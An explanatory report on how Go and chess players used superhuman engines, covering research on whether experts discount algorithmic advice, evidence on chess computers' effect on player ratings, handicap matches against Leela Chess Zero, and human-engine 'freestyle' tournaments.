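# How Professional Go and Chess Players Learned from Superhuman Engines

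## How engines judge moves and what selective use of advice means

Go and chess are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of chance. Professionals in both games train with engines, programs that play the game and score the moves available in any position. The best engines are superhuman, meaning they reliably beat the best humans in even games. Chess engines reached that level in the 2000s, and Go engines around 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but within a few years anyone could run a superhuman public Go engine, such as Leela Zero or KataGo.

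A player who studies with such a program can get an algorithm's advice on every move. Researchers have often found that experts in other professions give algorithmic advice too little weight, whether it is right or wrong. This report calls that habit blanket discounting. Go and chess professionals seem to be an exception. To judge whether they are, it helps to know how an engine arrives at its advice and what it would mean to use that advice selectively instead of copying it.

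### The two games and the engine's display

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely, then removes it from the board. Each player tries to control more of the board than the opponent by the end, and professional games often run past 200 moves. Black moves first, so White receives compensation, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, and the half point prevents a tie on points. Chess players move six kinds of pieces on a board of 64 squares. They aim for checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that no move can stop. Many games between masters end in a draw.

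Both games measure strength with Elo ratings, numbers that rise when a player does better than expected and fall when the player does worse. Only the difference between two ratings matters. For a player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a player rated 400 points above has 0.91. When the gap is wide, players can even out the game with a handicap. In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and in chess, the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece.

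For any position, a Go engine marks a few candidate moves on the board and shows each one's win rate, a likely continuation, and often an estimate of the final margin in points. The win rate is the engine's estimate of the chance that a side wins if both sides play on as the engine would. To produce it, a neural network trained on a very large number of games the engine played against itself first generates a short list of moves worth trying and an estimate of who is winning. A search then tries those moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, tries the replies, and so on, and devotes most of the computation to the lines that keep turning out well. A candidate's win rate is roughly the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search reaches after that move.

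Researchers can apply the same procedure to old games. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues had KataGo simulate 10,000 game patterns for each of 5.8 million decisions by professionals. They compared the win rate of each human move with that of the engine's best move.

Chess engines give similar information, but they traditionally score positions in pawns, so +1.0 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. A percentage in chess usually means the expected score rather than the chance of winning, because draws are common. In both games, the engine shows that a move is good and how play might continue, but it doesn't give reasons, so the player has to work them out.

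Suppose it is Black's turn in a game of Go and the engine gives move A a win rate of 54 per cent, move B 53 and move C 41. The win-rate loss of a move is the win rate of the engine's best move minus that of the move played. Playing A loses nothing, B loses 1 percentage point and C loses 13.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that before engines were publicly available, the average professional move stood 2.47 points below the engine's best. B is therefore better than the average professional move of that time, even though the engine ranks another move above it. The same paper defines an error as a move that lowers the win rate by 10 points or more, so C would count as one.

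Another common measure is the match rate, the share of a player's moves that are the engine's first choice. It counts both B and C as misses. Someone who played the equivalent of B on every turn would have a match rate of zero but an average loss of 1 point, well under 2.47. Shin and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of professional moves from 1950 to 2021 matched KataGo's, based on the first 60 moves of each game. The other 60 per cent could be as good as B, as bad as C, or worse, so the match rate alone is a weak measure of quality.

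Small gaps in win rate are unreliable. After a longer search, A and B might well change places, but C is unlikely to make up 13 points. How much win rate a move loses also depends on the state of the game. If Black already has a 98 per cent win rate, giving away a little territory barely changes it, but giving away the same amount in a level position can decide the game.

### Experts who discount algorithms

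The finding to which the players may be a counterexample comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, who measured how far people move towards advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and may then revise. From the three numbers follows the

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees an adviser's guess of 163 and settles on 153 has moved 10 pounds out of a possible 20, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives it a weight of 0, and adopting it outright gives it a weight of 1. When the adviser is a single person picked at random, the best general policy is averaging the two guesses, a weight of about 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35.

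Most of the paper is about lay people, and they favoured algorithms. In one experiment 202 participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. All of them saw the same advice, 163 pounds, against a true weight of 164. Those who read that an algorithm had produced the number gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who read that it came from earlier participants gave it 0.30. (Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged earlier guesses.)

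Experts behaved differently in Logg and colleagues' fourth experiment, which included 301 lay people recruited online and 70 national security professionals, most of them employees or contractors of the US government. Both groups answered the same four questions. One used the photograph again. For the other three, participants estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The researchers attributed the advice to people in half of the conditions and to an algorithm in the other half, but kept the numbers identical.

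The professionals took less advice than the lay sample, with a standardised difference of 0.60, which is sizeable for such studies. Lay people again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from other people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. This reduced the professionals' accuracy on the three forecasts. The two groups did about equally well with advice from people, but the lay people were more accurate than the professionals with advice from an algorithm.

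The professionals resisted advice in general, so the result is poor evidence that they especially disliked machines. The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it rests on three events. The advice for one of these was bad because it gave a 12 per cent chance of cyber sanctions, which were then imposed on 29 December 2016. Anyone who had started with a higher figure was therefore right to keep it. Four questions with one piece of advice each cannot show in any detail whether the professionals discounted good advice as much as bad. Logg and colleagues remark that people across their experiments seemed largely insensitive to the quality of the advice, which would fit with the professionals discounting all advice alike.

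Nobody in the experiment had seen the algorithm's record, whereas Go professionals had watched an engine beat one of the best players in the world. That gives the professionals a far better reason to listen, though a good reason may not be enough. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people. The best policy was to replace one's own guess with the algorithm's, a weight of 1, but the average weight was 0.34.

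The formula does not carry over directly to a board game. A person can move an estimate halfway towards the advice, but no move lies halfway between A and C. A player either plays the engine's move or doesn't, so the weight on advice corresponds to how often the player follows it. Professionals are also not allowed to consult engines during their matches, as Choi and colleagues point out. Engines can influence a tournament game only through what the player remembers and understands, so studies of such games measure learning more than compliance with advice.

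### What "selective" can mean

Selective use means following advice more often when it is right or usable than when it is not. The term covers at least three abilities that are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most obvious way to use advice selectively is to reject wrong advice. In a simplified example where each position has exactly one right move, an adviser names that move in 99 positions out of 100, and a player finds it unaided in 60.

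- A player who accepts everything scores 99.
- A player who spots the single wrong suggestion, and finds the right move in its place, scores 100.
- A player who sets the adviser aside in every second position, right or wrong, scores 49.5 + 30 = 79.5.
- A player who spots the wrong suggestion but also throws out five right ones scores 95.

If an engine's advice is right 99 times in 100, a player who always follows it scores 99, and one who rejects only the bad advice scores 100. A player who rejects slightly too much advice does worse than one who always follows it, and a player who discounts all advice does far worse. A sharp improvement in professionals' moves after engines arrive is therefore good evidence that they have stopped discounting the advice (or never did), but almost no evidence that they can tell good advice from bad. If the engine were right only 70 times in 100, always following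 it would score 70 while perfect selection would still score 100, so selectivity would be visible in the results.

Direct evidence that players use advice selectively would have to compare how often they follow the engine when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong. Such evidence is hard to collect because the engine is rarely wrong. If it makes one mistake per hundred positions, a sample of 1,000 positions will contain only about ten mistakes.

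Win-rate loss, the usual measure of move quality, compares each move with the engine's own best move. It therefore records a loss when a player correctly rejects a mistaken suggestion and no loss when a player copies it. Only an outside check, such as a stronger engine, a much longer search or a proof of the position's value, can show that the player was right to reject the suggestion.

A different skill is choosing, among sound suggestions, the ones a human can handle. The 54 per cent for move A assumes engine-like play afterwards. If A works only when Black finds a difficult follow-up, this player finds it half the time, and missing it lowers that figure by 10 points, then A is worth 54 − 5 = 49 per cent for this player. If the player can handle the simpler move B without trouble, B keeps its 53 per cent and is the better choice, even though the engine's ranking is correct for an engine.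 Choosing B doesn't involve rejecting wrong advice, so the evidence for this skill would be different, for instance players who pass over the top suggestion when a nearly equal one suits them and then play the next moves well.

A player can also choose when to consult the adviser. Suppose the player from the example above feels sure in 50 of the 100 positions and is right in 45 of them, but is right in only 15 of the other 50. Asking the adviser only when unsure raises the score from 60 to 94.5, while asking every time raises it to 99. Half the consultations thus bring nearly nine tenths of the benefit, which matters if consulting takes time or if the player learns more by thinking first. This result depends on the player being right more often when sure. If the player were right equally often in both halves, asking in only one of them would bring half the benefit.

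### Why feedback matters

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined whether experts can rely on that sense. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied the successful intuitions of people such as fire commanders. They agreed that a feeling of confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound, and proposed looking at where the judgement was learned. Skilled intuition requires stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. One of their standard examples is chess, for which they cite estimates that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs some 10,000 hours to acquire the skill.

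A game of Go or chess has a clear result. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, a book chapter that treats expertise as learning the links between cues and outcomes, gives winning or losing a chess match as its example of objective feedback. But the result comes only at the end and reflects every decision in the game together. A Go player who loses after 250 moves learns very little about whether move 12 was a mistake. Generations of players can therefore share a wrong opinion about the opening while being excellent at tactical fights, where opponents punish mistakes within a few moves. An engine scores each move separately within seconds. On Kahneman and Klein's account, that should improve intuition most in the parts of the game where the old feedback was worst.

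Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, offer a way to tell when such feedback will help and when it will mislead. A kind environment gives accurate and plentiful feedback that links outcomes to the actions behind them, while feedback in a wicked environment is poor, misleading or missing. As an example of a wicked environment, they describe an early twentieth-century New York physician who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands.

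Hogarth and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the setting in which people learn matches the one in which they apply what they have learned. A personnel manager who sees the later performance of only the applicants who passed a test cannot find out how the rejected ones would have done. Go had a somewhat similar problem before engines. If professionals agreed that a move was bad, nobody played it, so there were no games that could show they were wrong. An engine can evaluate a neglected move as easily as a popular one.

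Studying with an engine closely matches tournament play, since the board, the rules and the aim are identical. However, the engine's win rates assume that both sides will play the rest of the game like engines, and in a tournament two humans have to play it. A player who trusts a 54 per cent win rate without learning the follow-up is therefore relying on a number that isn't quite accurate for a game between humans.

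Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers had looked mostly at behavioural fields such as clinical psychology, and cognitive researchers at static ones such as physics. Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review lists chess masters among the competent experts, along with astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and accountants. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts are among those who performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they were competent at some of their tasks and not at others. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were among the features that distinguished the fields where experts performed well.

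The national security professionals who ignored good advice in Logg and colleagues' experiment do similar work to the intelligence analysts on that list, and they were answering questions whose outcomes would not be known for months. They differ from Go professionals not only in profession but also in the quality of their feedback and in the known record of their adviser. If the players do turn out to use their engines well, the conditions under which they learn may be the reason, and other experts might do the same under similar conditions.

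## Chess players and the first chess computers

Chess players had to decide how seriously to take computers decades before Go players did, and for most of that time the computers were the weaker players. Their history therefore shows what experts can learn from a weaker program, and how slowly opinions changed once programs became stronger than they were.

### What masters believed, from 1968 to 2018

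In 1968 the Scottish player David Levy bet a group of artificial intelligence researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. By 1971 he was an International Master, the title below grandmaster, with a rating of 2380. The best programs of 1974 played at about 1600, according to the ICGA, which runs the world championships for chess programs. With a lead of 780 rating points, Levy could expect to score about 99 per cent against them.

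Programs improved a good deal in the next four years, but Levy still won his bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, by 3.5 points to 1.5. He aimed for quiet positions in which the program had nothing concrete to calculate. His low opinion of computers had been correct for at least ten years. In December 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought, a predecessor of IBM's Deep Blue.

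Chess programs improved steadily enough that anyone who followed their ratings could see roughly where they were heading. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, examined the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The only notable jump it found, in 2008, was worth about four years of earlier progress.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. In the rematch of May 1997 he lost 3.5–2.5. Some of the machine's moves looked so unlike a computer's that he suspected human help. He later proposed that humans and engines play together. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so other players could learn from its games but could not practise against it. They could practise against Deep Fritz, a commercial program that beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik,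 4–2 in 2006. Kramnik did not win a game, and in one he overlooked a checkmate in one move.

By 2018 a grandmaster could go into a match against an engine expecting to lose. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes Tang's match of very fast games against Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer-developed chess engine separate from the Go engine Leela Zero. He scored 4 points out of 44, with one win and six draws, and said afterwards that he hadn't liked his chances.

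### How large a handicap a grandmaster needs

Once engines were clearly winning even games, interest moved to handicap games. Starting without a knight was far too large a handicap for an engine in 2008, when John Meyer, who held the title below International Master, won all four of his games against Rybka on those terms. Leela has had much better results since 2024. In the table, a classical game gives the human an hour or more and a blitz game only a few minutes.

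| Date | Human | Leela's handicap | Pace | Human–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | fast | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | fast | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | classical | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | blitz | 0.5–8.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz | 2–14 |
| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | rook | classical | 9–22 |
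| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for the human's knight | blitz | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara won clearly and Liang, nine months later, lost just as clearly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the change to a neural network that the developers had meanwhile trained for handicap games. Navara had faced an ordinary network with a setting that adjusts for a weaker opponent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in these games finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to make its position even worse to get winning chances. An engine that calculates against perfect replies gains little by doing that, because against such replies it would lose a knight down anyway. Much of the improvement therefore came from fitting the engine to opponents who make mistakes.

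Players do far better against Leela when they have more time to think. Benjamin, who had been IBM's official grandmaster consultant for the 1997 match, was rated only 2473 when he beat Leela at classical pace. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a forum exchange with Uri Blass (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reported two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. A day after that match ended, Caruana, then second in the world rankings, managed a single draw in nine blitz games. Nakamura's two points from sixteen games were a good result by comparison with those of other players from the world's top 50. They scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win, according to figures from Kaufman quoted in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025).

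Players still misjudge how much a piece is worth against such an opponent. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura later lost a blitz match 9.5 to 4.5 in which Leela gave up a rook, and was surprised that the larger handicap had not helped him more. At the classical event in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), players with an extra rook won only when the website's accuracy score for their moves was at least 97 per cent. In the newest challenge, where Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, Xiong was the only one of several grandmasters to come out ahead, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). He said that his many earlier fast games against another handicap version had helped.

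Kaufman selects the networks and tunes the settings for these versions, so most of the results come from an interested party, although the games are public. The project estimates that a player rated about 2600 would break even at classical pace with an extra knight, but this rests on little more than Benjamin's eight games and two wins in Jerusalem, one against an International Master and one against a player rated 2081. In another thread, Blass (2025) wrote that Leela would still lose to the top humans under those conditions, and that most chess players think it could never beat them.

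### A training partner on sale from 1977

Match results show how strong the machines were, but not whether players learned from them. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied this using the difference in access to chess computers between the West and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Manufacturers sold roughly 300,000 chess computers worldwide, either in 1979 alone or in total by then, and over a million West Germans had access to one by 1987. In the Soviet Union, chess computers were almost unobtainable until about 1989 because of a Western embargo on electronics and the lack of any domestic product.

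Before 1977 nobody had a chess computer. From 1977 to 1989 only Western Europeans had them, and after that Soviet players could get them too. If the computers helped, Western European players should have gained on Soviet players while only they had computers, and stopped gaining afterwards.

Gaessler and Piezunka followed about 20,000 tournament players, most of them Western European, through more than 500,000 games between 1970 and 2000. Hardly any had a rating below 1800. The main analysis is a difference-in-differences regression, which compares changes in one group with changes in another:

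rating of player *i* in year *t* = *aᵢ* + *β* × access + age effect + year effect + error.

Here *aᵢ* is the player's general level, and access is 1 if chess computers were available in the player's region that year and 0 otherwise. The age effects remove the usual course of a career, and the year effects remove any change common to both regions, so *β* measures the gain associated with access.

The estimate is 11 Elo points, with a standard error of 3. By the rating formula, gaining 11 points on an equal opponent raises a player's expected score from 0.50 to about 0.516, a relative improvement of 3 per cent. That is small, but it is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never used a chess computer. The year-by-year estimates are also consistent with an effect of chess computers. They show no systematic difference between the regions before 1977, a Western advantage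 that grew during the 1980s, and a return to the common trend after 1989.

The effect appears larger in games between the two regions, where access raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Even if every extra win replaced a draw, that would add 3 percentage points to the expected score, about twice what 11 Elo points would add. Part of the gap may arise because ratings are relative. If all Western players improve together, games among themselves don't change their average rating, which rises only through games against outsiders.

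Relative ratings also create a more serious problem, because a decline among Soviet players would look the same as progress in the West. Between 1980 and 1988, the mean rating of the Western players in Gaessler and Piezunka's comparison rose by 7 points, while that of the Soviet players fell by 19. They therefore used the engine Stockfish to score 21 million moves and calculated a measure that doesn't depend on the opposition: average centipawn loss, the chess counterpart of win-rate loss, in hundredths of a pawn. It fell by 0.36 with access to chess computers, but the standard error was 0.30, so this result cannot confirm the gain by itself.

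A further check compared people's games with White and with Black. The early machines always opened the same way when they had White, so owners typically took White themselves. Training with the machines should therefore have improved people's games with White more than their games with Black. Centipawn loss fell by 0.71 with White, which is statistically significant, and by 0.38 with Black, which isn't. But the difference between the two declines is not significant.

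Together, these results make it likely that chess computers helped, though the estimates are somewhat less precise than they appear. The data cover 20,000 players, but access differed only between two regions, so the players are not independent tests of the computers' effect. Some other advantage that Western players had between 1977 and 1989, and then lost, could produce the same pattern in the ratings.

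### Who gained

Gaessler and Piezunka listed over 500 commercial chess computer models and compared the strength of the best one available each year with each player's rating to see who benefited. The early models played at amateur level at best, while those at the end of the period reached grandmaster level and above. Players gained more when the best machine was stronger than they were, and this gain grew as machines improved.

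Choi and colleagues describe this as a benefit only for players with lower skill or less training. That follows the introduction of Gaessler and Piezunka's working paper, where they write that the effect is "confined to" players weaker than the machine. In the results section they write "predominantly", which fits the estimates better because the regression shows a positive and significant general effect of access alongside the larger gain for weaker players. Players with plenty of human opponents also benefited, though the effect was smaller by about a quarter for each standard deviation increase in chess events per player in their country.

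One weakness of this analysis is that it uses a player's rating both as the outcome and to decide whether the machine was stronger than the player that year. Gaessler and Piezunka ran a placebo test that offers some reassurance, in which they pretended that the machines were 250 or 500 points stronger than they were. The extra gain shrank considerably and was often indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that the machines' actual strength matters.

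The result for human opposition suggests that the machines helped by giving players an opponent when human ones were hard to find. A club player in a region with few tournaments can't easily find someone of the right strength to play every evening, but a chess computer is always available. Players with access to one also entered fewer tournaments, which suggests they replaced some of their practice against people with practice at home.

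Chess computers did not perfectly replace human training partners. Gaessler and Piezunka counted an opponent's move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was among the largest tenth. In games between the regions, such a blunder raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by slightly under 30 for those with access. They suggest that machines don't make careless human mistakes, so players who train with them get less practice at exploiting such mistakes. The difference is small, and players with access still won more often even when the opponent had blundered. Part of the difference could also arise because players who already win more often have less room to benefit from a mistake.

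### The quality of moves since 1890

In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) used a chess engine to judge the moves in more than 24,000 professional games from 1890 onwards, which let them compare players a century apart by the same standard. Individual players improved quickly until their early twenties, peaked at around 35 and later declined. Later generations played better than earlier ones, and the improvement sped up towards the end of the twentieth century, when chess programs for home computers became common.

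Timing is the main evidence for the computers' influence, and it is weak because other things changed in the same years. Large game databases spread, the end of the Cold War brought Soviet players and their training methods to the West, and more people could start young and play full time. No group of elite players in the 1990s had these other advantages but lacked engines. Gaessler and Piezunka's comparison includes a group without engines, but only up to 1989, before home programs could challenge the best players.

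A rise in engine-approved moves may also exaggerate how much players understand, because someone who has memorised an opening from a computer plays the engine's moves for as long as the opponent follows the same line. Gaessler and Piezunka reduced this problem by starting their measurement at White's twelfth move, but by the 1990s a well-prepared grandmaster could often follow known opening moves beyond that point.

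### What a weaker machine can teach

A chess computer can act as an opponent or a judge, and its strength matters differently in each role. Even a mediocre opponent lets a player try out an opening or practise converting a won endgame as often as necessary. But a master can predict most of its replies, which is probably why weaker players gained the most. Computers also have uses that do not depend on how well they play. Kramnik, who grew up in Russia without them, listed opening books and game collections among the tools he had missed, along with strong sparring partners that never tire.

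A machine weaker than its user is useful for judging moves only if the user can check its suggestions. Suppose a master finds the right move in 80 positions out of 100 and the machine finds it in 60. Following the machine every time would lower the master's score to 60. But if the machine is also right in 60 per cent of the 20 positions that the master gets wrong, a master who could recognise those 12 right moves and reject every wrong suggestion would score 92.

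How many of the 12 a real master would recognise depends on the kind of mistake. If the machine shows that a move loses a knight in three moves, the master can play through the line and confirm it. The master can't check a different opening plan in this way when the machine simply rates it higher, and has good reason to trust their own judgement over a weaker player's. A weak machine can therefore point out an expert's oversights but has little chance of changing the expert's general ideas about the game. This would fit the fact that Crazy Stone, a program well below the level of Go professionals, had no effect on them. Levy and his contemporaries were right to give little weight to the computers' strategic advice, and counting how often they rejected it would have made good judgement look like blanket discounting.

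## Games played by humans and engines together

In the form of chess that Kasparov proposed after losing to Deep Blue, players can consult an engine while their clock is running. They decide at every move whether to accept its suggestion, so these games are almost a direct test of how strong players treat advice. The games can also show whether a person improves on the engine's play.

### Kasparov and Topalov in León

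Kasparov tried playing with engine help in June 1998 in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster who later ranked first in the world. They played six games, and each player had 60 minutes per game. Both could use engines in every game but could search databases of past games only in the third and fourth, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*.

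Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without engines shortly before their match with engines, Hartston (1998) reported in *Chess*. With engines, each player won two games and they drew the other two. Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off, in which neither man had time to use his computer, according to Polhill (1998) in *CHESS*.

In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that he had been the better calculator but lost this advantage because the engines protected both players equally from tactical mistakes. He also thought the games were far from perfect, because the players had little time to consult their machines.

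Ten games are weak evidence that engines narrowed the gap between Kasparov and Topalov. If Kasparov won 70 per cent of their games with or without engines, and they never drew, he would still win four in a row 24 per cent of the time and win no more than three out of six 26 per cent of the time. Both would happen together about 6 per cent of the time, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

No one seems to have recorded which engine suggestions the players followed. After Kasparov lost the first game, The Independent (1998) joked that he seemed to be following his engines' advice rather less, but this was a guess based on his moves. The León organisers kept the format for five years and then returned to ordinary rapid chess, according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*.

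### Two amateurs and three computers

In 2005 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which was developing the chess machine Hydra, sponsored a "freestyle" tournament on a server run by the German software company ChessBase. Participants could use any help they liked, including engines, books and grandmasters. Untitled players had to get through a 48-entrant qualifier. The main event started with 43 teams or individuals and was played at 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move.

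A team named ZackS won the Freestyle tournament's qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and its main event with 6.5 out of 8, finishing a full point ahead both times. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) lists 3.5 points for a 16-processor Hydra playing alone and 4 for a 32-processor version with human help. ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600.

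The winners turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. Some people suspected that a grandmaster had helped them. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that many guessed it was Kasparov, who denied it. The rules would have allowed such help, but the two say they had none.

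They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They first chose candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each then analysed different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They also knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. They believed they could overcome the horizon effect, an engine's failure to detect consequences just beyond its search depth.

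The third game of the final, the only decisive one, shows how the team used its time. Stephen had already tested the opening in hundreds of engine games and had found an important attacking move in a recent correspondence game. After 16 moves the team had two minutes more than it started with, because each move added seconds to the clock, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes. The team used this lead to find out which plans worked.

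At move 23, nearly all the engines ranked a quiet pawn move, h3, first. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, because Black would then have to misplace his own queen to advance his centre pawns. They played h3 on the next turn. A few moves later Fritz still rated Black's position slightly better, but by move 34 almost any engine showed a forced win for White.

The players had their own reason for not playing the engines' first choice, as players who use engines selectively should. But their decision doesn't prove that the engines were wrong. The two moves may have been about equally good, and Stephen thought Black might have been lost in practice several moves earlier.

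A game from ZackS's quarter-final is similar. The spectators' engines all expected the rook move Re1, but ZackS first played a different rook move, which the commentator in ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) found more convincing. Re1 followed three moves later. Here we don't even know whether ZackS overruled an engine, since their own engines may have suggested the move after a longer search.

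The method also failed at times. In another game of that quarter-final, the pair could not reach a clear conclusion about a complicated position in the time they had, and were soon close to losing. In the next game they had their opponent in trouble, but argued about how to continue and missed the best move. Comparing engines takes time, and their recommendations probably differ most often in the positions where players have the least time.

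### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov concluded from the tournament that, generally, a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The results support the first part fairly well for 2005. Human-assisted teams finished ahead of both Hydra entries and took seven of the eight quarter-final places. The eighth went to Dieb Fritz, a four-processor machine, which then played the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was using a weaker computer. In one of their games, White's pawns became stuck on dark squares, the same colour as White's remaining bishop. Black exchanged pieces and won an endgame in which that bishop was nearly useless. ChessBase suggests that Kosyrev may have foreseen this more than 20 moves ahead, which engines of the time could not do.

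The comparison between the two Hydra entries is less helpful. The entry with human help scored half a point more, but it also had twice as many processors and ran a new version that its operators had installed two days before the event and had not fully tested.

The second part of Kasparov's claim rests on one team, ZackS. They were almost certainly strong, because 12.5 points from 15 games before the knockout stage would be hard to get by luck. But nobody measured how good each team's process was. Kasparov inferred that ZackS had a better process from the fact that they won despite their low ratings, and there are other possible explanations for the win. They had prepared their openings thoroughly, and Stephen had experience with engines that a grandmaster could not have gained by copying the team's routine for a weekend. A single game also decided the final.

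ChessBase drew almost the opposite conclusion before the final. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and it called this combination "much stronger" in general than even vastly superior hardware without human help. But eleven of the 43 entrants in the main event had come through the qualifier for untitled players, so the other 32 were titled players or prominent computer teams. Titled players could therefore have made up nearly three quarters of the field, in which case they would be expected to take about six of the eight places even if a title made no difference.

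Both conclusions also come from interested parties. Kasparov had invented this form of chess, and ChessBase sold Fritz and ran the server.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence. It compared the same players in conventional tournaments, tournaments for humans with engines, and tournaments for engines. Strength at conventional chess did not predict success with an engine, and in some analyses stronger players tended to do worse. This supports Kasparov's view that playing with an engine requires different abilities.

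Knowing chess may still help in freestyle tournaments. A weak player has little reason to enter one unless they are unusually good with engines, while a grandmaster may enter just for the prize money. Among entrants, the stronger chess players could therefore tend to be less skilled with engines, even if both skills help.

### The human share as engines improved

An engine can make a person play much better without the person making the engine any better. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, distinguish these two effects. If *P* stands for performance,

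gain for the human = *P*(human with engine) − *P*(human alone),

gain for the team = *P*(human with engine) − the larger of *P*(human alone) and *P*(engine alone).

ZackS clearly played much better with engines than without, since its players' ratings were too low for them to have challenged grandmasters unaided. To find out whether the team also played better than the engine, the engine would have to play alone under the same conditions. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a meta-analysis of experiments in many fields, which found that people did better on average with AI help, but that the combination did not on average beat the better of the person and the AI working alone.

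Seven more PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments followed by 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a team of humans and engines won all eight. But unassisted machines were catching up. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a 32-processor computer, "Mission Control", won the 2007 qualifier for the sixth event against 111 other participants.

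Mission Control then came sixth in the final. The winner was a team led by Vasik Rajlich, an International Master who had written the engine Rybka. His wife Iweta, also an International Master, supplied the team's most successful opening, according to Nickel in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Amateurs kept competing, and ChessBase lists Cramton among the finalists of the eighth event. But a win by an engine's author is much less surprising than the 2005 result, and is weak evidence of what an ordinary player can add.

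Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) looked at the moves instead of the results. He used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse 850 performances of at least 100 moves each from the eight freestyle events, and 849 by computers playing alone between 2005 and 2008. Freestyle teams had 42 of the 50 highest match rates, compared with about 25 expected if the two groups were equal. Their average error per move was slightly larger than the computers'.

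The match rates may favour teams because a team that compares several engines and plays the move they agree on will tend to agree with another engine too, even if that move is no better. The measure of error is biased towards computers, because many of the best computer performances came from matches with much more thinking time than the freestyle teams had. Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds analysing a move, so it may have counted some correct decisions to overrule an engine as errors. Regan's results are therefore compatible with either a modest human contribution in those years or none.

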